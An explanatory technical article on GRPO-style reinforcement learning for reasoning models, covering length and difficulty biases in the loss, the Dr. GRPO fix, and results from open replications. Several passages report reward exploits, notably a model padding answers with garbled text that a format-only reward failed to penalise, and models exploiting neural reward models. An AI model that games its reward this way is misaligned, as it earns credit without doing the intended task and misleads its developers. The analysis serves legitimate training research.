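# Exploits and training failures reported in open replications of reasoning-model reinforcement learning

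## How reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, and which open runs are compared

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Developers produce this behaviour mostly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each round of training makes the text that led to correct answers more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, showed how far this works on its own. It described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base model, a network that had only learned to continue text, without first seeing worked examples of reasoning. Researchers call this method zero RL.

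Academic groups and companies soon began to replicate the method openly, and over the next eighteen months some of them ran it for thousands of steps, on models of up to a trillion parameters. Their reports describe large gains in mathematics and programming. They also describe recurring problems that each start somewhere in the ordinary training cycle: answers that grow longer without getting better, damage from cutting answers off at a length limit, degenerate text that still earns a reward for its format, and models whose answers to a question become nearly identical.

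### One training cycle

The cycle begins with sampling, in which a program draws a batch of questions and has the current model, called the policy, write several answers to each. Each answer is a rollout, and all the rollouts for the same question form a group. The model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, so the answers in a group differ. An answer ends when the model produces a special end token. If the answer reaches the maximum length first, the program cuts it off, which is called truncation.

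A verifier, usually a short program, then checks the final result. For a math problem, it extracts the answer from a box or a pair of tags and compares it with the reference answer. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reasoning is not graded. DeepSeek chose such rules over a neural network that judges answers because its researchers had found that models learn to exploit such networks during large-scale training. They also added an equally weighted reward for enclosing the reasoning in prescribed tags.

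The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and scales the difference to get the rollout's advantage. Training makes the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The last stage is to update the model's parameters, which can be done several times with one batch of answers. In each rollout step, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers, split them at random into 16 portions of 512, and made one gradient update on each portion. Papers differ on whether a "step" means a rollout step or a gradient update.

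### The GRPO objective

Most of the open runs take their rule for advantages and updates from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, write out the quantity it maximizes token by token:

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+J_2+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]
$$

$$
J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)
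$$

$$
\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}
$$

$$
r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}
$$

The first line averages over the $G$ answers in a group, where $J_i$ is the contribution of answer $o_i$. The sum in the second line runs over the $|o_i|$ tokens of that answer, and the expectation averages over questions $q$ and sampled answers. $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Training code minimizes the loss, which is the negative of this expression.

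The probability ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it sampled the answer. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1. Further updates on the same answers move the ratios away from 1, and the clipping range $\varepsilon$ limits the incentive to move them further. With the common value of 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a bad answer stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping therefore has almost no effect in a run that makes a single update per batch. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a more polished model than R1-Zero, explaining that a low value discards the gradient of many tokens while a high one can make training unstable.

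A sample-level loss first averages the token terms within each answer by dividing by the answer's length (the factor $1/|o_i|$), so every answer counts equally. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this favours long wrong answers. A token-level loss averages or sums over all tokens together, which gives long answers more total weight. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, so the formula alone does not show how DeepSeek's code weighted tokens.

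The KL penalty, with its coefficient $\beta$, keeps the model $\pi_\theta$ close to a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The usual estimate for each token is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta-\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)-1$, which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Several open projects dropped the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that it comes from an older kind of training in which a neural network supplied the reward, and the penalty kept the model producing the kinds of text that the network could judge accurately. A rule that checks the final answer is not limited to certain kinds of text in this way.

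As an example of how the advantage is calculated, suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question and 8 are correct. The rewards are eight ones and eight zeros, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

If only one of the 16 answers is correct, the mean falls to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to about 0.242. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore doubles the advantages in the evenly split group and roughly quadruples them in the lopsided one, an effect that Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. If all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from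 the question. A bonus that every answer in the group receives also cancels out. If every answer in the first example also received a format reward of 1, the rewards would be 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward from each point in an unfinished answer, and uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for every token. It also usually subtracts the KL penalty from each token's reward, whereas GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss.

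### What DeepSeek reported, and what outsiders had to reconstruct

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates. Its answers lengthened throughout, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

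The curve does not fit that description at step 8,200, where length and accuracy both jumped when the engineers raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The authors attribute the jump to that change. Other groups still came to treat growing length as one sign that a replication was working.

DeepSeek's results were hard to replicate. When the *DAPO* team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 30 points on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. The *DAPO* team suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details, and pointed to other groups with similar difficulties. A later revision of DeepSeek's paper gives many of the missing numbers, including the learning rate, the KL coefficient, the number of answers per question and the length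 limits. But groups working in the spring of 2025 had to find their own settings by trial and error, and much of what they published describes what went wrong.

### The open runs

Five of the projects compared here practise zero RL. Of these, only *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO. It rewarded correctness alone and set the two parameters that govern PPO's advantage estimates to 1, which makes each token's advantage the final reward minus the value model's prediction. DeepSeek's own comparison supports setting one of those parameters, λ, to 1. On a mathematics benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at its usual 0.95, but came close to GRPO once the researchers raised it to 1. The largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, a point above DeepSeek's run on the same base model.

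In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models from several families, with 8 answers per question. They looked beyond Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models because most replications use them, and they already follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues, who proposed a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, found that Qwen2.5 models readily answer questions without a prompt template. They suspect that pretraining included question-and-answer text. If so, "zero" RL on Qwen2.5 starts from something closer to a fine-tuned model than the name suggests, and a failure seen there may look different on a base model without such pretraining.

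*DAPO* stayed with Qwen2.5-32B and reached 50 points on AIME 2024 after changing how GRPO clips, averages, selects questions and handles overlong answers. The newest and largest project, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), trained base models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters. Only its first stage is strictly zero RL, because the team then fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the first-stage model's answers before resuming reinforcement learning.

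The other three projects start from models that have already learned to reason from examples. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) both use "distilled" models, which are smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. These models already write more than 10,000 tokens per AIME problem on average, so an increase in response length means something different for them than for a base model that starts at a few hundred. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses models first trained with supervised learning on about 32 billion tokens. Its recipe, ScaleRL, was used for the longest run compared here, at up to 100,000 hours of GPU time.

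In the table, B and T stand for billions and trillions of parameters, K for thousands, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Reported by | Date | Starting model and size | Training problems | Length limit (tokens) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Hu and colleagues | March 2025 | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 32B | 129K, mathematics and reasoning | not stated | 1,200 steps (32B) |
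| SimpleRL-Zoo | Zeng and colleagues | March 2025 | ten base models, 0.5B to 32B | about 8K per difficulty level, school and competition mathematics | – | at least 100 iterations (24B) |
| DAPO | *DAPO* | March 2025 | Qwen2.5 base, 32B | 17K, mathematics with whole-number answers | 20,480 | half the steps of DeepSeek's own 32B run |
| Dr. GRPO | Liu and colleagues | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | the harder levels (3 to 5) of the MATH dataset | – | 27 hours on 8 GPUs |
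| Skywork-OR1 | He and colleagues | May 2025 | distilled Qwen, 7B and 32B | 105K mathematics and 13.7K code, before filtering by difficulty | raised in stages: from 8K or 16K to 32K (7B), from 16K to 24K (32B) | released at 2,160 and 1,320 steps (7B) and 1,000 steps (32B) |
| NVIDIA's prolonged training | *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 136K in five domains | 8K, then 16K | about 3,000 steps |
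| ScaleRL | Khatri and colleagues | October 2025 | 8B model; Llama-4 Scout (17B active, 16 experts) | 53K, mathematics | 16,384, including the question | 7,400 steps (8B), 7,100 steps (Scout) |
| Ring-Zero | Tang and colleagues | July 2026 | Ling-2.5 base, 104B and 1T | mathematics, – | 4K, doubled in stages to 64K | first stage: 5,200 steps (104B), 3,600 steps (1T) |

The same number of steps in the last column can mean very different amounts of training, because Open-Reasoner-Zero updates the policy once per rollout step, NVIDIA's run four times, and DAPO sixteen times.

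The number of steps in NVIDIA's run is also uncertain. The team reports stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but nothing else about the run supports that figure. *BroRL* (2025), which uses NVIDIA's prolonged training as its baseline, reports that the training plateaued at 3,000 steps, and the table uses that number. Khatri and colleagues describe their own 7,400 steps as 3.5 times as long as NVIDIA's run, which implies about 2,100 steps. The 3,000 and 2,100 figures may refer to different points in a run that NVIDIA kept extending.

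### Exploits, artifacts and failures

The reports do not use the same terms for what went wrong. They variously describe a rise in answer length as a sign of better reasoning, a trick the model has learned, or a form of instability. The cause matters more than the symptom, because a faulty loss formula and a poorly designed reward need separate fixes. A better verifier, for example, cannot correct the loss formula.

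A *reward exploit* is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designers of the reward wanted to measure. Tang and colleagues tested a format reward on their 104-billion-parameter model that required only tags around the reasoning. The model began adding garbled text after its answer and never stopped on its own. Its answers grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The garbled text earned no extra reward, but it wasn't penalised either, because the rule accepted answers that the designers would have rejected. The runaway growth stopped when the team gave no reward to answers that did not end properly.

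An *objective artifact* is behaviour favoured by how the loss is computed but not by the reward. The standard example is GRPO's division by answer length. If two wrong answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens get the same score from the verifier and the same advantage of −1, training pushes down the probability of each token in the longer answer only a tenth as hard. The fix is to change the loss formula, and the verifier can stay as it is.

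In an *optimization failure*, training stalls or damages the model in a way that neither the reward nor the loss favors. Entropy collapse is one example. Entropy measures the randomness of the model's next-token choices, and *DAPO* reports that it fell quickly in early experiments, until the answers within some groups were nearly identical. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so every advantage in the group is zero and the group provides no learning signal. The distinction from objective artifacts is not perfectly sharp, because *DAPO* attributes the collapse partly to the upper clipping bound, which is part of the loss. But the bound only makes it harder for rare tokens to become common. The objective does not give uniform groups a higher value, and a collapsed model ends up doing worse on the objective than one that had kept exploring.

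## How dividing the loss by response length favours long wrong answers

GRPO divides the loss on each answer by the answer's length, so it penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. A model could therefore write increasingly long wrong answers without reasoning any better, and its developers could mistake the extra length for deeper thinking. Liu and colleagues described this length bias in March 2025, along with a difficulty bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their modified version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisors.

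### The bias in a group of four answers

Suppose the model answers a question four times, twice correctly and twice incorrectly, and each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Because half the answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. At the first update on a fresh batch, the weight on each token is the answer's advantage divided by its length.

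| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a fixed divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

When GRPO divides the loss by response length, a wrong answer ten times as long as another gets a tenth of the penalty per token. If two correct answers differ in length by the same factor, training reinforces the shorter one ten times as strongly per token. GRPO therefore favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. With a fixed divisor, an answer's length does not affect the weight of its tokens.

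One might object that the long wrong answer has ten times as many tokens, so that the total penalty is −1 for both. That is true, and it is what "every answer counts equally" means. But equal totals are not what maximizes the expected reward. To see what they do maximize, leave out the standard deviation and treat the group's mean reward as a fixed number $b$. GRPO's update is then the one that an ordinary policy gradient, with no division by length, would make if the reward were

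$$
R'(o)=\frac{R(o)-b}{|o|}
$$

With $b = 0.5$, a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores −0.005 on this scale, and one of 1,000 tokens scores −0.0005. A model that cannot find the right answer can still improve its score by writing more. The verifier gives 0 to both wrong answers, so the incentive comes from the formula alone.

The incentive to write longer wrong answers disappears when every answer to a question is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. In other groups, the advantages still add up to zero, so the pull toward long wrong answers has the same total weight as the pull toward short correct ones, and the average length may rise little or not at all. The clearest sign of the bias should therefore be a widening gap between the lengths of wrong and correct answers. That gap can appear only if the model writes differently when it is likely to fail, for instance on hard questions.

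### Why neither divisor belongs in the objective

Training is supposed to maximize $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$, the average reward over questions and sampled answers. A standard identity turns the gradient of that average into a quantity that a program can estimate from samples:

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(o)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big]
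$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, with no division by the number of tokens.

Estimates from a few samples are noisy, and subtracting a baseline $B$ from the reward reduces the noise. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $B$ does not depend on the token in question. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero (the formula omits the preceding text for brevity):

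$$
\mathbb{E}\big[B\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t)\big]=B\sum_{o_t}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(o_t)=B\,\nabla_\theta 1=0
$$

With the group's mean reward as the baseline, Liu and colleagues arrive at

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\big(R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\Big]
$$

Strictly, the group mean depends on answer $i$'s tokens because it includes that answer's reward. This is harmless because multiplying $R_i-\mathrm{mean}$ by $G/(G-1)$ gives $R_i$ minus the average reward of the *other* answers, and that average is a valid baseline. For groups of 16 the factor is 16/15, which a slightly larger learning rate compensates for.

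Neither $|o_i|$ nor the standard deviation appears in the result. Dividing every term by the same constant would only rescale the learning rate, but length varies between answers and the standard deviation varies between questions, so dividing by them changes how much each answer and each question counts.

### The bias toward very easy and very hard questions

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, give GRPO's advantages in closed form. If $k$ of the $G$ answers to a question are correct, then

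$$
\hat{A}_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}
$$

The table applies this to groups of 16 and sets the results beside the plain difference from the mean, which Dr. GRPO uses.

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO: correct / wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +0.94 / −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
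| 8 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 12 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.06 / −0.94 |

Part of the extra weight on a rare correct answer is legitimate, because even without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, a lone correct answer in a group of 16 counts for nearly twice as much as one of eight correct answers (0.94 against 0.50). The division raises that ratio to almost four. A single wrong answer among 15 correct ones gets a weight of the same size as the lone correct answer's, with the opposite sign.

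Liu and colleagues describe this as giving higher weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. That is true relative to the unbiased gradient, but a question with mostly right or mostly wrong answers still counts for less than one with an even split. Under GRPO, the absolute values of the 16 advantages add up to about 7.7 with one correct answer and 16 with eight. Under Dr. GRPO, the sums are about 1.9 and 8. The question with one correct answer therefore has about half the weight of the evenly split one under GRPO and about a quarter under Dr. GRPO. Normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually across a whole batch, so the divisor is the same for every question.

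This bias is less clearly harmful. In a large group the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. Dividing the gradient of $p$ by that number gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which also increases with $p$ from 0 to 1. So the update still pushes the success rate up on every question, and the division changes only how strongly. The length term is worse in this respect because it ranks a long wrong answer above a short wrong one, which the reward never does.

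### The same division in PPO code

Projects that used PPO instead of GRPO could still have the length bias. The PPO formula sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in the PPO loss of all five open codebases they examined. These were three general training libraries (trl, OpenRLHF and verl) and the code of Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero (the predecessor of SimpleRL-Zoo).

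The mismatch between formula and code predates GRPO. The authors speculate that it came from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length blocks. Averaging the loss over such a block divides by a constant and helps numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, the same averaging function divides by the length of the sampled answer, which varies. A one-line change fixes this by replacing the answer's token count with a fixed number, such as the maximum answer length.

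The early replications Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero both reported that answers grew longer under PPO. If their code also divided the loss by length, these results are not evidence that the growth was independent of GRPO. The audit covers code from March 2025, but by 2026 Huang and colleagues describe averaging over all tokens together as the default in verl.

### What happened when the divisors were gone

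To test the fix, Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so no format reward could influence the length. At first, answers lengthened in both runs as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, answers kept lengthening under GRPO, but their growth stayed limited under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and Liu and colleagues report no loss in reasoning performance.

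The comparison removes the length and standard-deviation divisors together, so it does not directly show how much of the difference comes from dividing by length. In theory, the length divisor is the more likely cause, because the standard deviation is the same for every answer in a group and cannot by itself favour a long wrong answer over a short one. Dividing by the standard deviation could still affect length indirectly, by shifting training toward harder questions.

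The team also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. Its average over the five benchmarks was 51.4, against 46.6 for SimpleRL-Zero's model of the same size and 45.9 for Open-Reasoner-Zero's. These models differ in their training questions and prompts as well as in the loss, so the result shows that a model can do well without the divisors, but not that removing them helped.

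A further experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from Meta that is weak at mathematics. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised its benchmark average only from 3.3 to 6.8. After additional pretraining on mathematical text and question-and-answer pairs, the same method raised the average to 20.7. When GRPO was used on the model with this additional pretraining, accuracy and answer length rose together, the pattern that made R1-Zero famous. Dr. GRPO removed much of the lengthening, so at least part of what looked like emerging long reasoning came from the loss formula.

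The paper raises the possibility that the bias also explains why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, but measurements in its appendix are evidence against it being the main cause. R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, answered the same 500 MATH questions. The average length of their answers, excluding truncated and badly formatted ones, was as follows.

| Answers | Base model (characters) | R1-Zero (characters) | Growth |
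|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The length bias favours shorter correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers grew eightfold in length. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after reinforcement learning. The authors attribute this difference to hard questions, which call for longer answers and also cause more errors. Long wrong answers are therefore not in themselves a sign of the bias. Detecting it requires training the same model with and without the division by length.

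### Whether later runs show the same lengthening

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked at which answers cause the growth in response length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They used GRPO and, separately, a simpler rule that raises the probability of the model's correct answers and lowers that of its wrong ones. Under both methods, wrong answers on the test puzzles first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly. When they trained on correct answers alone, wrong answers stayed about as short as correct ones.

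The lengthening thus depended on training against wrong answers, as the theory predicts. But the researchers did not test a version that kept the wrong answers and dropped the division, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the division. Leaving out wrong answers is not a good remedy, because it lowered accuracy on Countdown to 53.6%, compared with 65.9% for the simpler rule with wrong answers included and 71.4% for GRPO.

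Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested this more directly in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They compared GRPO's averaging within each answer with a token-level loss, which removes the length bias inside the group much as Dr. GRPO does. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each answer left wrong answers much longer than correct ones and made training unstable. DRPO, a separate algorithm that also averages within each answer, had the same problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both methods trained stably.

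Nohara and colleagues explain this by the spread of lengths among answers to the same question. Over the first ten steps, the standard deviation of those lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled one. If all the answers in a group have similar lengths, dividing by length is nearly the same as dividing by a constant and causes little bias. Zero RL starts from base models, so the division is most likely to matter there.

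A failed replication of GFPO in the same paper fits this account. GFPO is meant to shorten answers by training only on the shortest ones in each group. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question and kept the 8 shortest, yet on two models the answers ended up longer than without the filter. They suspect that the filter discarded long wrong answers that training would otherwise have discouraged. If so, GFPO is an extreme case of the length bias, because the longest wrong answers received no penalty.

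Other measurements showed a weak effect or none. *R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths for 100 test questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones had stayed at 212. This fits the expected bias, but a few unusually long answers could produce a difference of that size in such a small sample. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with both kinds of averaging. Answers settled at 680 to 700 tokens when the loss was averaged within each answer and at roughly 660 to 690 when it was averaged over all tokens. These runs lasted only 160 steps with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and answers did not keep growing under either loss, so there was little time or room for the bias to affect length.

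*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect should generally be weak because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to a GRPO step, so their opposite effects on length roughly cancel. It predicts larger problems in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens and so discards many more tokens. The cancellation argument is sound for average length, which is what most training logs show, but wrong answers could still grow longer while correct ones get shorter.

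### Whether the fix changes accuracy

In the available comparisons, removing the division changes accuracy by a few points at most, and doesn't always raise it. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested this on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, training it in separate runs on wrong answers only and on correct answers only. The wrong-answer runs are a demanding test because every update in them favours length. In those runs, removing the division lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 35.0 to 33.2 and on AMC 2023, another competition set, from 68.8 to 68.3. In the correct-answer runs, both scores fell by less than a point.

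The correction may have shortened answers a little in those runs. Capping the wrong-answer model at 8,192 tokens during the test lowered its AIME score by 5.3 points without the correction and 4.9 points with it. The small effect is consistent with what Nohara and colleagues found for the same model, whose answers vary little in length to begin with.

The next table compares averaging the loss within each answer, as GRPO does, with averaging it over all tokens. Wang and colleagues averaged scores over eight mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues used six benchmarks, including one in programming, and recorded the best score during 500 steps of training and the score at the end. DAPO-17k and Polaris are sets of training problems.

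| Comparison | Model | Averaging within each answer | Averaging over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, DAPO-17k | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 best, 34.5 final | 36.0 best, 33.6 final |
| Huang and colleagues, Polaris | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1 best, 31.7 final | 35.4 best, 32.9 final |
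| Huang and colleagues, DAPO-17k | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 best, 44.8 final | 48.8 best, 43.6 final |
| Huang and colleagues, Polaris | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1 best, 46.1 final | 48.4 best, 43.5 final |

Huang and colleagues conclude that averaging over all tokens suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose answers vary more in length, while averaging within each answer suits Qwen3-1.7B. The role they give to varying length agrees with the explanation by Nohara and colleagues, but some of the scores don't fit the conclusion. On DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished higher with averaging within each answer, and on Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B got its best score with averaging over all tokens. Some of these gaps may be noise.

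The fix might also fail to raise accuracy because, in theory, it can make updates noisier. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *VL Norm* that the gradient from a single answer gets noisier in proportion to its length, and they confirmed this on 128 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one question. Dividing by length gives the noisiest answers less weight. For a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, their formulas make the noise of Dr. GRPO's update, relative to its size, about 1.7 times that of GRPO's. The difference disappears if the answers are equally long.

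Their own method is meant to give an unbiased update with as little noise as possible. It weights each answer by $1/|o_i|^{\alpha}$ and then rescales the weights to the same total in every group. On Countdown, DAPO with this method reached in 375 steps the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000. But with $\alpha=1$ the relative weights within a group are exactly GRPO's, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer again gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token one. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to its content, but the length bias arises because the two are related. The speed-up on Countdown suggests that some of the bias can be worth accepting in exchange for less noise, at least on a task with fairly short answers.

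## Why answers kept lengthening under other losses, and what length penalties did

A token-level loss, which weights all tokens equally, kept answer length under control in *DAPO*. This is the expected result if a sample-level loss, which averages the loss within each answer, penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. In the Ring-Zero project, however, the token-level loss increased length, while the sample-level loss kept it flat.

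### Two opposite results

*DAPO* reports that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. The sample-level loss penalized each token of these answers only slightly, so training failed to suppress these patterns, and both entropy and answer length rose. The paper also suggests that the model may have learned too little from long answers with good reasoning. *DAPO* therefore switched to a token-level loss.

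The team added its changes to GRPO one at a time, and the token-level loss raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42. The team valued it more for stabilizing training and making length grow "more healthily". The recipe already penalized answers close to the length limit when the team added this loss, so the loss was not the only change affecting length in the run that scored 42.

Tang and colleagues chose a token-level loss to encourage long reasoning, because base models tend to answer briefly. On their 104-billion-parameter model, answer length grew strongly under this loss but stayed flat under a sample-level loss.

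Other work agrees with Ring-Zero. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), DAPO's token-level loss consistently produced longer answers than GRPO, without necessarily making them more accurate. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* multiplies the loss on each answer by its length to undo GSPO's division by length, and answers then lengthened faster. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), weighting tokens equally "quietly rewards length independent of correctness", and averaging within each answer removes the bias. Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite when they derived Dr. GRPO.

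### Ring-Zero's "length inertia"

Tang and colleagues call the continuing growth "length inertia" and support the idea with two observations. Answers to simple questions that the model got right at its first attempt kept getting longer as training went on, although shorter ones had already been enough. This is suggestive, but if the team picked new questions from each batch, the set would have come to include harder ones as the model improved, which could explain some of the growth.

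The team also trained with length limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Answers were nearly twice as long on average with the higher limit, but the reward was only marginally better. The lower limit had therefore been holding length down with little loss of reward. The higher average doesn't show that the model became wordier on all problems alike, as the team concludes, because much longer answers to the hard questions alone would also raise it.

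The authors propose that answers lengthened because a token-level loss gives longer answers more credit, so the model learns that "merely generating more tokens is a mathematically safer way" to collect reward. *Comparative Analysis* similarly suggests that the model extends its output to accumulate rewards along the way.

### Whether longer answers collect more credit

There are no rewards along the way to accumulate. The verifier gives one reward per answer, and every token in the answer shares the same advantage. A token-level loss does give a long answer more total weight, but it does this for wrong answers as well as correct ones. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the formulas of Huang and colleagues give the sum of all token weights as

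$$
\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|\,\hat{A}_i=\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\big(\bar{T}_{\text{correct}}-\bar{T}_{\text{wrong}}\big)
$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average length of the correct or wrong answers. The sum is zero if the two averages are equal. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens, while the wrong ones average 6,000. The correct answers then carry a total weight of +32,000 and the wrong ones −48,000. Longer answers collect more credit overall only if correct answers are longer than wrong ones.

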